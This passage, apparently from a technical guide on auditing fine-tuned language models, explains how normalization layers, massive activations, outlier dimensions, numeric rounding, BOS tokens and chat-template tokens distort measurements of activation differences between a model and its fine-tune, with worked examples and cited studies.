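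Finally, the gains stretch some dimensions and compress others. Let $h = (0, 0, 100)$ and let the gains be 3, 0.5 and 1. The differences (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) are equally long and both tangential, but the first changes the output by 0.26 and the second by 0.043. If all dimensions shared one gain, the two changes would be equal. Normalization with a shared gain works identically in any orthonormal basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a model with it and found that the model performed as well as one with standard LayerNorm.

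The gains alone don't determine how a difference affects a module, because the module multiplies its normalized input by a weight matrix $W$. Since $W(\gamma\odot x) = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,x$, weights a third as large cancel a gain of 3. An auditor who multiplies δ by the derivative of RMSNorm therefore gets the change in the module's input, not the change in its output.

### When the difference is not small

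The first-order formula becomes less accurate as δ grows, with an error roughly proportional to the square of the relative difference. An exact expression is available. Let $a$ be the radial part as a fraction of $\|h\|$, negative if it points against $h$, and let $b$ be the length of the tangential part as a fraction of $\|h\|$. As long as $a$ is greater than −1, the activation turns by an angle θ with

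$$\tan\theta = \frac{b}{1+a},$$

and if all gains are 1, the normalized output changes by $2\sqrt d\,\sin(\theta/2)$. For a purely tangential relative difference of 0.8, about the size that a single mistyped letter produces at the affected token, θ is 38.7 degrees and the first-order formula overestimates the change by about a fifth.

If both models have the same RMSNorm gains, the cosine between their activations determines exactly how much of the difference remains after RMSNorm. The relative difference also includes the radial part, which RMSNorm removes, so it does not determine this amount.

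The radial part alone does not turn the activation, but it appears in the denominator of the exact expression, so it changes the angle by which a tangential part of a given length turns the activation. Inside a model, the two parts can arise at different layers.

### The delayed effect of a radial change

In a Pre-LN model, a radial change disappears from the modules' normalized inputs but stays in the stream. Suppose the stream has length 100 and the next module adds an update $u$ of length 30 at right angles to it. The sum points 16.7 degrees away from the old direction, because $\tan 16.7° = 0.3$. Suppose fine-tuning then scales the stream by 1.5 at every token before it reaches this module. The normalized input doesn't change, so if the module's weights are also unchanged, the module adds the same $u$. But the stream now has length 150, so the update turns it by only 11.3 degrees. If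 fine-tuning had halved the stream instead, the same update would have turned it by 31 degrees.

Since

$$1.5\,h + u = 1.5\left(h + \tfrac{u}{1.5}\right),$$

and the next normalization discards the factor in front, lengthening the stream by half has the same effect on the next module's input as leaving it alone and shrinking the update by a third. Each later update counts for less in the same way, while the embedding and the outputs of early layers keep more of their share. From the second module onwards, the inputs differ in direction as well, so the modules' outputs start to differ too.

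In the same example, δ is $0.5h$ before the update, so it has length 50 and is entirely radial. After the update, δ is still $0.5h$, but the original activation is now $h+u$, which points in a different direction. Relative to that direction, δ has a radial part of 47.9 and a tangential part of 14.4. An auditor who looked only at tangential parts would find no difference at one layer and a difference at the next, even though δ was the same and fine-tuning had not changed the layer in between. The local change defined earlier would be zero for that layer.

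How much a radial change matters therefore depends on how many layers follow it. After the last layer, only the final normalization and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token, act on the stream. The normalization removes any purely radial change made at that point, so the output probabilities stay the same. In BERT and other models that normalize the stream itself, a later normalization removes any difference in length that has not yet changed the size of an update relative to the stream.

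Experiments on single models support the idea that radial changes are milder than tangential ones but not harmless. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (He, Zhang and Yan, 2026) splits each module's update into parts parallel and perpendicular to the incoming stream, then removes one or the other. In the feed-forward modules of Qwen3-0.6B, removing the parallel part raised the model's loss on web text by 0.12, while removing the perpendicular part raised it by 16, a total failure. This may be partly because the perpendicular part is larger. In the same model's attention modules, the parallel part made up only about 9 per cent of the output's squared length, so removing the perpendicular part removes nearly all of the output.

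The parallel part of the feed-forward updates also matters more than that result suggests. When He and colleagues multiplied it by factors above 1 or below 0 in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the model's predictions deteriorated quickly. Such factors change the length of the stream at every layer, which is a much larger disturbance than rescaling it once.

### The radial share of real fine-tuning differences

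How much of δ is radial in practice? No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured this for the difference between a model and its fine-tune, although the calculation is easy. With $g$ again for the ratio of the two lengths and $c$ for the cosine, the radial share of the squared length of δ is

$$\rho = \frac{(gc-1)^2}{1+g^2-2gc}.$$

If δ pointed in a random direction, its expected radial share would be $1/d$. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the radial part would typically be less than 2 per cent of δ's length, and ignoring it would introduce almost no error. A share much larger than $1/d$ would mean that fine-tuning had systematically changed activations along their own direction.

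Published studies tend to report only the cosine. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a model with a version trained by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and found that the cosine between corresponding activations fell from 0.987 at layer 1 to 0.489 at layer 28. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found an average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) of about 11 per cent after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and about 5 per cent with a technique meant to limit drift. The paper uses cosine distance rather than Euclidean distance on the grounds that direction is more sensitive to changes in meaning. That is sensible for its purpose, but the radial share cannot be calculated from cosine distance. The table combines each of the two cosines from *Beyond Fixed Directions* with two hypothetical length ratios.

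| Cosine | Length ratio $g$ | Relative difference | Radial share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.987 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| 0.987 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 80% |
| 0.489 | 1 | 1.01 | 26% |
| 0.489 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 4% |

With a cosine of 0.987, the share could be negligible or overwhelming. In the third row, the activation's length has not changed, yet a quarter of the squared length of δ is radial. The activation has turned by 61 degrees, so less of it points in the old direction, and δ has a component against $h$. Because a large rotation can produce a radial part without any change in length, reporting $g$ and $c$ themselves is clearer.

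Some evidence suggests that real fine-tunes change lengths. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared the weight matrices of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with those of an instruction-tuned version and a version trained on long reasoning traces. Training had multiplied nearly all the large singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs, by about the same factor. If the matrices that write into the stream stretch their inputs more, modules write longer vectors and the stream probably grows too. The size of the resulting radial part is still unknown, because comparing weights does not measure it.

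In *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on small budgets, Verma (2026) tracks whether training moved activations "outward" from the original model's or pulled them back towards a shorter version, and argues that this direction predicts capability better than distance does. The main evidence is two training runs on one model, in which the run that drifted outward reached a validation accuracy of 0.650 and the run that retracted reached 0.555. But the drift in the better run later changed sign while its accuracy stayed high, which Verma interprets as consolidation. If high accuracy is compatible with either sign, two runs are not enough to show that the sign matters. The book also reports a signed drift rather than the share of δ that is radial.

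### What LayerNorm removes in addition

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries before it rescales. Let $\mathbf 1$ be the vector whose entries are all 1, and let $z = (h-\mu\mathbf 1)/\sigma$ be the activation after this subtraction and rescaling. The first-order change is then

$$\gamma\odot\frac1\sigma\left(I-\frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top-\frac1d zz^\top\right)\delta.$$

The $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ term removes any shift that is equal in all dimensions. The $zz^\top$ term removes the part of δ along the centred activation, just as RMSNorm removes the part along $h$. *KiteNorm* (2026) proves that $\mathbf 1$ and $z$ are orthogonal, so removing one part does not affect the other.

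If $h = (3, 1, -1, -3)$ and $\delta = (2, 2, 2, 2)$, then $\delta$ is at right angles to $h$ and almost as long. Adding $\delta$ to $h$ therefore turns the output of RMSNorm with equal gains by 42 degrees, but LayerNorm's output does not change.

A uniform shift is also lost more thoroughly than a radial change. *Transforming Rank* (2026) notes that mean subtraction removes a fixed direction without rescaling anything. The direction is the same for every token, and the removal is exact however large the shift is. Because σ does not depend on the mean, a uniform shift doesn't reduce the effect of later updates. If every module and the final output use LayerNorm's results, the shift cannot affect a prediction, but it still adds to the length of δ and possibly to that of $h$. Subtracting the mean from both activations before measuring them removes the shift. In a model with RMSNorm, the same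 subtraction would discard a part of δ that the modules receive.

### When fine-tuning changes the gains

So far γ has been the same in both models. If fine-tuning changes it too, the change in the normalized output has a second term:

$$\gamma^{\mathrm{ft}}\odot\frac{\sqrt d}{\|h\|}\left(I-\hat h\hat h^\top\right)\delta \;+\; \left(\gamma^{\mathrm{ft}}-\gamma^{\mathrm{orig}}\right)\odot\sqrt d\,\hat h.$$

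The second term does not involve δ, so the outputs can differ even when the two models' activations are identical. For $h = (30, 40)$ in both models, raising the first gain from 1 to 1.2 changes the output from (0.849, 1.131) to (1.018, 1.131). This change of 0.170 is larger than the one the tangential difference caused in the earlier example.

For most normalization layers, the effect of changed gains becomes measurable one step later, when the module that receives the altered input writes something different into the stream. The split into carried-over, reactive and local change counts this effect as local. The exception is the final normalization. No layer writes to the stream after it, so fine-tuning could change its gains, and with them the model's predictions, while δ stayed at zero in every layer.

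In the fine-tunes studied, the normalization gains hardly change. Verma reports a relative change of 0.000005 in the normalization weights of a 14-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on all weights, compared with about 0.001 for the attention and feed-forward weights. The gains did not change in a second model, which was fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training almost never updates normalization parameters, and *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found nearly all of them unchanged.

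Rounding may account for part of this. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so a smaller increase to a gain of 1 can vanish when the model is saved. These results also come from reinforcement learning and preference training, and supervised fine-tuning with a higher learning rate might behave differently. An auditor can compare the gains directly in a fraction of a second, since a model with 32 layers, 4,096 dimensions and two normalizations per layer has only about 266,000 of them, including the final ones. Identical gains rule out the second term. If the gains differ, the auditor also needs to check the weights that follow, since a change in those may cancel the difference.

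### Decoding δ through the final normalization

Some methods use normalization to interpret δ. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to a vector from the middle of the model, as if the layers in between did nothing, and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. When the input is δ, the result is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\delta)\big).$$

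If the final normalization is RMSNorm, $\mathrm{norm}(k\delta) = \mathrm{norm}(\delta)$ for any positive number $k$, so a difference of length 0.01 yields the same tokens with the same probabilities as one of length 100 that points the same way. The Jacobian lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues also use, first multiplies the vector by a matrix that approximates the effect of the remaining layers. Normalization still comes afterwards, so the length cancels there too.

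Normalization also hides how much individual differences cancel when they are averaged, because it rescales whatever is left to the standard size. A list of tokens with high probabilities is therefore not evidence that the average difference was large. The other two ways in which ADL interprets δ don't preserve its size either, because a short δ is multiplied by a larger factor. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a language model chooses the factor by which Patchscope multiplies δ before inserting it into a prompt. For steering, which adds δ to the model's activations while it generates text, a search finds the largest factor that keeps the text coherent.

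Decoding δ also differs from decoding both activations and subtracting the results. Before the softmax, with RMSNorm and unchanged gains, the two calculations give

$$W_U\left(\gamma\odot\frac{\sqrt d}{\|\delta\|}\,\delta\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U\left(\gamma\odot\frac{\sqrt d}{\|h\|}\left(I-\hat h\hat h^\top\right)\delta\right),$$

where the expression on the right holds to first order. For a tangential δ, they rank the tokens in the same order but on different scales. Decoding δ directly exaggerates the scores by a factor of $\|h\|/\|\delta\|$, which is 50 for a relative difference of 0.02, and the softmax turns such inflated scores into very confident probabilities.

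For a radial δ, even the ranking is misleading. If δ is (3, 4) and $h$ is (30, 40), the two vectors point the same way, so decoding δ gives exactly the same tokens as decoding $h$. Subtracting the two models' decoded activations instead gives zero for every token. An auditor might think fine-tuning had added the tokens decoded from δ, when the original activation already encoded them. Removing the radial part before decoding avoids this problem, but if δ is almost entirely radial, normalization scales the short remainder up to full size.

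Diff Mining, another method in Petrowitsch and colleagues' comparison, looks for the tokens whose actual output scores fine-tuning raises most often. Each model applies its final normalization before computing these scores, so subtracting them keeps the size of the change but leaves out the part of δ that the normalization removes.

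## Massive activations and outlier dimensions

At a few tokens, one or two entries of the residual stream are so large that they account for nearly all of the vector's norm. Such a token can dominate any average of raw magnitudes, and the relative difference between the model and its fine-tune at that token depends almost entirely on those entries.

### Definition and location

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "massive activation" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* for an entry whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's activations. If the other entries of a 4,096-dimensional vector roughly follow a normal distribution, their Euclidean norm is about 95 times the median magnitude, so the massive entry is more than ten times as large as the rest of the vector combined.

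In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations lie in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break, so a sequence contains at most four of them. In one example their magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median magnitude was 0.2. They appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and then shrink. Other models have massive activations in their own fixed dimensions, but the tokens vary more. Llama 2 13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral, a model made up of several expert networks, also has them at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

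The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. The largest entry in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 across 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) stayed at 5.47. When they set the same few entries to zero, perplexity became infinite. Setting an equal number of median-sized entries to zero did no harm. They concluded that massive activations act as constants that the model stores at tokens with little meaning of their own.

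Massive activations may give attention a constant term. In the layers after they appear, most attention goes to the tokens that carry them, which are then called attention sinks. Attention copies nearly the same vector from these sinks to every later position. When Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with learned constants in each attention head, it had no massive activations. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, reproduced this for GPT-2 but not for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, whose largest activation was 1,512 with the constants and 1,416 without them. The need for a constant is therefore at best part of the reason massive activations form.

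Comparisons between models depend on the length of the whole activation vector as well as its largest entry. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured the length of the BOS activation in two models, counting layers from zero.

| Layer | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
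| 5 | 593.7 | 265.0 |
| 11 | 593.3 | 265.1 |
| 15 | 594.7 | 265.1 |
| 20 | 594.6 | 268.8 |

In both models the BOS activation was around 14 times as long as a typical activation at the same layer, which implies a typical length of about 42 in Llama and 19 in Mistral. The length of the BOS activation rises steeply and then plateaus, whereas activations at other tokens grow steadily.

Ruscio and colleagues also found that the BOS activation was identical across prompts. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's activation at every layer depends only on its own embedding and the weights. The activation difference at BOS is therefore the same vector for every prompt, and averaging over prompts does not reduce its norm.

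### How a feed-forward module writes them

Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, traced the massive activations of Llama 3 8B to the feed-forward module in the second of its 32 layers. In Llama models, this module computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = D\,\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(Gx)\odot Ux\big),$$

where $G$, $U$ and $D$ are weight matrices. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Each entry of the product inside the brackets is the output of one neuron, and $D$ has one column per neuron, which is the direction that neuron writes into the stream.

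A handful of the module's neurons already had extreme values before it wrote to the residual stream. When Oh and colleagues zeroed the input weights of the top five, 0.0005 per cent of the model's parameters, average perplexity on three collections of text rose from 8 to 123. When they kept those five and zeroed the input weights of all the other neurons in the module, perplexity rose only to 21. The residual stream carries the massive entries from this one module through the middle layers. If fine-tuning alters what the module writes, the same difference appears in δ at nearly every later layer, an extreme case of the inherited change described earlier.

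Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined the module's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, entry 894 of the normalized input was 8.8 at the first token, while every other entry was below 2 in magnitude. At the other tokens, entry 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0. To test whether this entry triggered massive activations, they fed the module random vectors. The output contained massive activations when the largest value was in position 894, but not when it was in position 0 or 1742.

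The formula above explains why one input entry can have this effect. Suppose entry $i$ has a large positive value $x$ and the other entries are moderate. Neuron $j$ then receives approximately $xG_{ji}$ through one matrix and $xU_{ji}$ through the other. If $G_{ji}$ is positive, SiLU lets the first factor through, and the neuron's output is their product. Adding up all neurons gives

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\,G_{ji}>0} G_{ji}\,U_{ji}\,D_j,$$

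where $D_j$ is column $j$ of $D$. In Llama 3.2 1B, with $i = 894$, a single neuron accounts for 99.98 per cent of the squared size of the terms in this sum. Its column already has the shape of a massive activation, with a few huge entries and many tiny ones, so the module's output takes the same shape.

Because the massive activation grows with the square of the trigger, it increases by about 2 per cent if fine-tuning raises the trigger by 1 per cent. If the same relation held in Llama 3.2 3B, a BOS activation of length 593 would change by about 12, which is more than a quarter of the length of an ordinary activation.

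Mao and colleagues found a trigger of this kind in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In some of these models, the trigger has to be strongly negative instead of positive. Like the earlier paper, theirs identifies neurons 7890 and 10411 as the main sources in Llama 2 7B, although one analysis started from the module's input and the other from its intermediate values.

However, the trigger does not fully determine how much attention the first token receives, so something else about that token must also attract attention. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first token received 89 per cent of attention in the next layer. When Mao and colleagues overwrote the trigger, this share stayed the same for values down to −2.5, including values typical of ordinary tokens, and fell to 46 per cent only at −7.5 and below. They also note that some models have more diffuse triggers, and that their account does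 not explain why training selects one particular entry.

### Differences between model families

Sun and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a BOS token, although many models expect one. Owen and colleagues examined 18 models both with and without it. Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B have massive activations only when a BOS token is present. The Gemma 3 models have them in both cases, but they are much smaller without BOS. OLMo 2 7B has none even with BOS.

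Some models also depart from the usual locations and depth profile. In Falcon-7B and two of the Gemma 3 models, massive activations also occurred at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". In Gemma 2 2B and several Gemma 3 models, the largest values climb across layers instead of jumping once and staying level. Owen and colleagues suggest that this may be because these models normalize each module's output as well as its input. An auditor therefore has to look for massive activations in the specific model being audited, using the same special tokens as the comparison.

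The models also differ in how much they depend on these entries. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text before and after Owen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero, with BOS included.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.7 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

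If we treat each intervention as a difference between two models, δ at the affected token is about as long as the original activation in every row, but the effect on prediction ranges from negligible to total failure. Replacing the entries with their averages did not change the perplexity of any of the five models. So we can infer little about the consequences of even a very large δ at these tokens without testing them.

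### Outlier dimensions

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream that has large values at many tokens, whereas massive activations are far larger and occur at very few tokens. Sun and colleagues used an older criterion that counts a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6 at more than 6 per cent of tokens and in more than a quarter of layers, in over 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 such dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B. None of these dimensions had massive activations.

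In a 2023 paper on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues found entries above 6 in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer of a small model. They suspected that something in training favoured individual coordinates, so they trained a version in which every module read from and wrote to the residual stream through its own random rotation. The outliers nearly vanished, and the model performed just as well. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it scales each weight's update separately. If that is right, outlier dimensions are a by-product of training that the model doesn't need, whereas Llama models fail without their massive activations.

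Outlier dimensions distort measurements at every token. Suppose 40 of a vector's 1,280 entries have a magnitude of 6 and the rest have a magnitude of 1. Those 40 are only 3 per cent of the entries but make up 54 per cent of the squared length. Changing all 40 by 10 per cent adds more to δ than changing the other 1,240 by 10 per cent. Leaving out the first token removes much of the distortion from massive activations but has no effect on the distortion from outlier dimensions. Applying the same rotation to both models' activations afterwards doesn't help either, because it leaves every length and cosine unchanged.

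Some models have both massive activations and outlier dimensions. According to Oh and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B has noticeably large values in the same dimensions at all tokens, and a BOS token at the start produces a value more than ten times as large as those at other tokens.

### Raw magnitude exaggerates changes at these tokens

In Llama 3.2 3B, the BOS activation has a length of 593 and an ordinary token's activation has a length of 42. If fine-tuning changes the BOS activation by 1 per cent and the ordinary one by 10 per cent, the differences have magnitudes of 5.9 and 4.2. A ranking by raw magnitude then puts BOS first, although the ordinary activation changed ten times as much proportionally.

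In Llama 2 7B, the largest entry already varies by about 141 from one sequence to another, and the model predicts equally well when that variation is removed. An ordinary activation in the same layer has a norm of roughly 19, estimated as 95 times the median. If fine-tuning shifted the largest entry by 141, the norm of δ would be about seven times that of an ordinary activation, probably with little effect on the model's predictions.

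Pooling the tokens before dividing is also risky, because one BOS token then counts as much as about 200 ordinary tokens. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the BOS activation unchanged and changes every other activation by 10 per cent. The pooled relative difference is about 3 per cent for a prompt of 20 tokens, 7 per cent for one of 200 and 9 per cent for one of 1,000. An auditor could easily conclude that the fine-tune affected long prompts more than short ones.

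### Relative difference and cosine hide changes there

Dividing by the length of the original activation creates the opposite problem. A difference of length 4.2 is a relative difference of 10 per cent at an ordinary token but only 0.7 per cent at BOS.

The cosine is even less sensitive. Suppose the BOS activation consists of one massive entry and a remainder of length 42, and fine-tuning replaces the remainder with a perpendicular vector of the same length. Only the massive entry stays the same, yet the cosine is 0.995 and the relative difference is 0.10. Sun and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Timkey and van Schijndel, who found values of up to 3,000 in some dimensions of GPT-2's late layers and showed that these dimensions dominated several standard similarity measures.

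These low readings are partly correct, because normalization shrinks the change before it reaches the next module. A Llama 2 7B activation with massive entries of 2,557 and 1,507 has a root mean square of about 46, so RMSNorm with gains of 1 reduces an ordinary entry of 0.2 to about 0.004. This also explains why different words carrying massive activations look extremely similar after normalization, as Sun and colleagues found.

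The BOS token also affects later positions, however. If later tokens give it 89 per cent of their attention, any change in its value vector reaches all of them at nearly full strength. In models whose last layers shrink the massive entries, the other entries again make up a larger share of the BOS vector in those layers. A fine-tune could therefore make a change at BOS that looks tiny by relative difference or cosine but shifts the activations at every later token by a similar amount.

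### Rounding can create or erase a difference

Models often run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 512 and 1,024, the values it can represent are 4 apart, so an entry of 589.9 rounds to 588 and an entry of 590.1 rounds to 592. If a model computes 589.9 and its fine-tune computes 590.1, the entry in δ is 4 instead of 0.2. A difference of 4 is almost as large as a 10 per cent change in an ordinary token's activation vector of length 42. Rounding can also erase a real difference, since 590.1 and 593.9 both become 592. The spacing grows with the value, and at 2,557, the average for the largest entry in Llama 2 7B, it is 16.

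The residual stream can lose updates in the same way while the model runs. If the stored value is 592 and a module adds 1.9, the sum rounds back to 592. Fifteen such updates in a row would leave the entry at 592, whereas exact arithmetic would give 620.5. If fine-tuning changed those updates slightly, the change might never appear in δ. Converting the saved activations to a more precise format does not recover the lost updates.

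The rounding error is proportionally small, since a spacing of 4 is less than 1 per cent of 593, so it mainly affects raw magnitudes and comparisons with very light fine-tunes. A more serious problem is that the float16 format cannot represent numbers above about 65,500. Owen and colleagues report that activations in Gemma 3 exceeded this limit and became infinite. Subtracting one infinite value from another does not give a usable number, so a single such entry makes the length of δ undefined.

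### When a BOS token moves the massive activation

Adding a BOS token can move a massive activation from one token to another. Oh and colleagues ran the short text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through several models with and without BOS. The table lists the tokens where they found massive activations.

| Model | Without BOS | With BOS at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | First word, first period | BOS, first period |
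| Llama 2 13B | First word | BOS |
| Llama 3 8B | First word | BOS |
| Mistral-7B | First period | BOS |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | None | BOS |

In Mistral-7B, the first period loses its massive activation when a BOS token comes before the text. The result without BOS contradicts Sun and colleagues, who list the first token among the positions with massive activations in Mistral-7B, so the location may depend on the setup. Ruscio and colleagues found a similar shift in attention when they moved the BOS token from position 0 to position 8. In Mistral-7B, the head that attended most strongly to position 8 then gave it 94 per cent of its attention on average. The figure for Llama 3.2 1B was 92 per cent, but position 0 still received 59 per cent from the head that attended most strongly to it, so the attention sink did not move completely.

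Suppose an auditor runs the original Mistral-7B on plain text without BOS and the fine-tuned model on the same text with BOS, perhaps because a chat template adds it. The auditor then subtracts one model's activations from the other's at matching text tokens. At the first period, the original model's activation is massive and the fine-tuned model's is not. If the massive activation has the length measured for BOS, 265, and the ordinary one has a length of 19, δ must have a length between 246 and 284. It would be about this long even if fine-tuning had changed no weights.

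The relative difference depends on which model ran without BOS. If it was the original, the long activation is in the denominator and the relative difference is about 1. If it was the fine-tuned model, the denominator is 19 and the relative difference is about 14. Neither number measures the effect of fine-tuning. To measure the effect of formatting alone, the auditor can run the original model in both formats and subtract one set of activations from the other.

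### Do massive activations stay fixed under fine-tuning?

Instruction tuning seems to leave most massive activations in place. Sun and colleagues compared chat or instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral with the pretrained models. The positions and values stayed largely the same, except that the massive activation at the line break disappeared in Mixtral after tuning. Massive activations in pretrained Mixtral can reach 7,100, so δ at a line break could be very large. Fine-tuning itself would cause this difference, not a mismatch in formatting, but nobody seems to have tested whether losing the activation affects Mixtral's behavior.

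The neurons that produce the massive activations also stay largely the same after instruction tuning. Oh and colleagues list the five most extreme neurons for ten pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In every pair, both models had these neurons in the same layer and shared the same top neuron. All five neurons matched in five of the pairs, and four matched in the other five. Plots of the largest activations by layer were almost identical before and after tuning.

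Evidence from a reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 also suggests that the mechanism behind massive activations survives heavy fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues traced the model's massive activations to neurons 2427 and 198, which are also the top two in Oh and colleagues' list for Llama 3 8B. This is not a direct before-and-after comparison, because Llama 3.1 is slightly later than Llama 3.

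None of this evidence is precise enough to rule out a large δ. A 1 per cent shift in an entry of 2,557 is about 26, which would be invisible in a plot of values in the thousands but is larger than the norm of an ordinary activation in Llama 2 7B. A massive activation can therefore stay in the same place, come from the same neurons and keep roughly the same value, yet still contribute the largest difference in the sequence.

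The evidence for LoRA is less direct. Verma reports that LoRA left the token embeddings unchanged, while full fine-tuning altered them. The BOS token therefore enters the original model and such a LoRA fine-tune as the same vector. Its activation can still change later, because the trained additions affect the attention and feed-forward modules that turn this vector into a massive activation.

Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA on instruction data, then set the pretrained input weights of the three most extreme neurons to zero. Average accuracy on five tasks fell from 76.0 to 40.4 per cent, so the fine-tuned model still depended on those neurons. To reduce this dependence, the researchers fine-tuned with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, and randomly switched off the pretrained weights of the top five neurons, less often as training went on. The same test then lowered accuracy only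 from 76.4 to 72.7 per cent.

These accuracies do not measure how far LoRA moved the massive activation itself. An auditor can measure this for the BOS token with very little computation, by running BOS alone through both models and subtracting the activations at each layer. This is enough because no later token can affect the activation at BOS.

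## Chat-template tokens and other fixed positions

Besides the BOS token, many tokens stay the same whatever the user writes. They come from the chat template and often from a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. Differences at these positions can be large because the original model never learned the template's markers, or because chat tuning gave them a new function. But these positions also hold some of the clearest information about a fine-tune, so excluding them loses that information.

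### Markers that a base model never learned

Training adjusts a token's embedding mainly when the token occurs in the training text. Llama 3 uses special tokens to enclose each role name and end each message, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. PyTorch's documentation describes these tokens as untrained in the Llama 3 base model and recommends a format without them when running that model without fine-tuning.

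Sources differ on whether the untrained embeddings are zero or random. *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, a modified copy of the base model, reports that the original weights for all three markers are zero. AI Engineer's summary of a 2024 talk by Daniel Han lists the same markers as untrained and describes a graph in which unused tokens have an average of zero. *Meta-Llama-3-8B-InitializedEmbeds*, another modified copy, describes the embeddings as randomly initialized. An auditor can check by reading the markers' three rows in the embedding matrix.

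Zero and random embeddings affect δ differently. RMSNorm maps a zero vector to zero, and Llama's attention modules have no bias terms, so a marker with a zero embedding has a zero query in the first layer. Attention then gives every available token the same score and averages their value vectors. After one layer, the base model's activation at the marker is therefore a blend of the preceding text, and it would be the same for any of the three markers. The fine-tuned model starts from a trained embedding, so δ equals that embedding before the first layer. The relative difference and the cosine are undefined at that point because the base model's activation has length zero.

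A random embedding has no learned meaning either, but RMSNorm rescales it to the same size as any other. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two language models in which the embeddings of several new chat markers kept their random starting values until mid-training, a stage between pretraining and chat tuning. This did no harm in the smaller model, but in the larger one the mismatch with ordinary embeddings caused gradient spikes and wider instability. The developers therefore started each marker from the average embedding of the word fragments in its name and trained only the embedding and output layers for 100 steps. An auditor who used a checkpoint from before mid-training as the original model would be comparing trained markers with random ones.

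Other developers train the markers in the base model. Qwen says in its description of Qwen3.5-9B-Base that the turn markers are already trained, so that LoRA fine-tunes can use the chat template without updating the embeddings. This removes the embedding problem, but if the base model learned the markers from chat-formatted text, some chat behaviour may predate the fine-tuning that δ covers.

Which case applies cannot be inferred from a token's name. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of under-trained tokens, found that some special tokens that should have been completely untrained had apparently appeared in the training data, probably because code repositories and guides to language models contain them as text.

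### What chat tuning does at these positions

There are two reasons to expect chat tuning to change the activations at template tokens, even if their embeddings are well trained. First, the model predicts the first word of the answer at the last template token, which is usually a line break. Almost anything can follow a line break on a web page, but in a chat the prediction at that position determines whether the answer begins as help, a refusal or a question. Second, every training conversation contains the same markers, so every example adjusts the weights through the same few positions.

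The position also suits this function because a token after the user's message can draw on the whole message. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, cite earlier findings that template tokens hold summaries of the preceding text and that refusals rely on information gathered at those tokens. A large δ at a template token may therefore reflect a real change in how the model handles requests, an embedding that the original model never learned, or both.

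### One difference vector from a thousand prompts

Activations at positions before the user's text cannot depend on that text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) call these prefix positions in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They include the BOS token, the system prompt with its markers, and the template tokens that open the user's turn. If an auditor runs 1,000 prompts that share a prefix, each prefix position yields 1,000 copies of one difference vector. The template tokens after the user's message are also the same in every prompt, but their activations vary with the message, so each prompt provides a new observation there.

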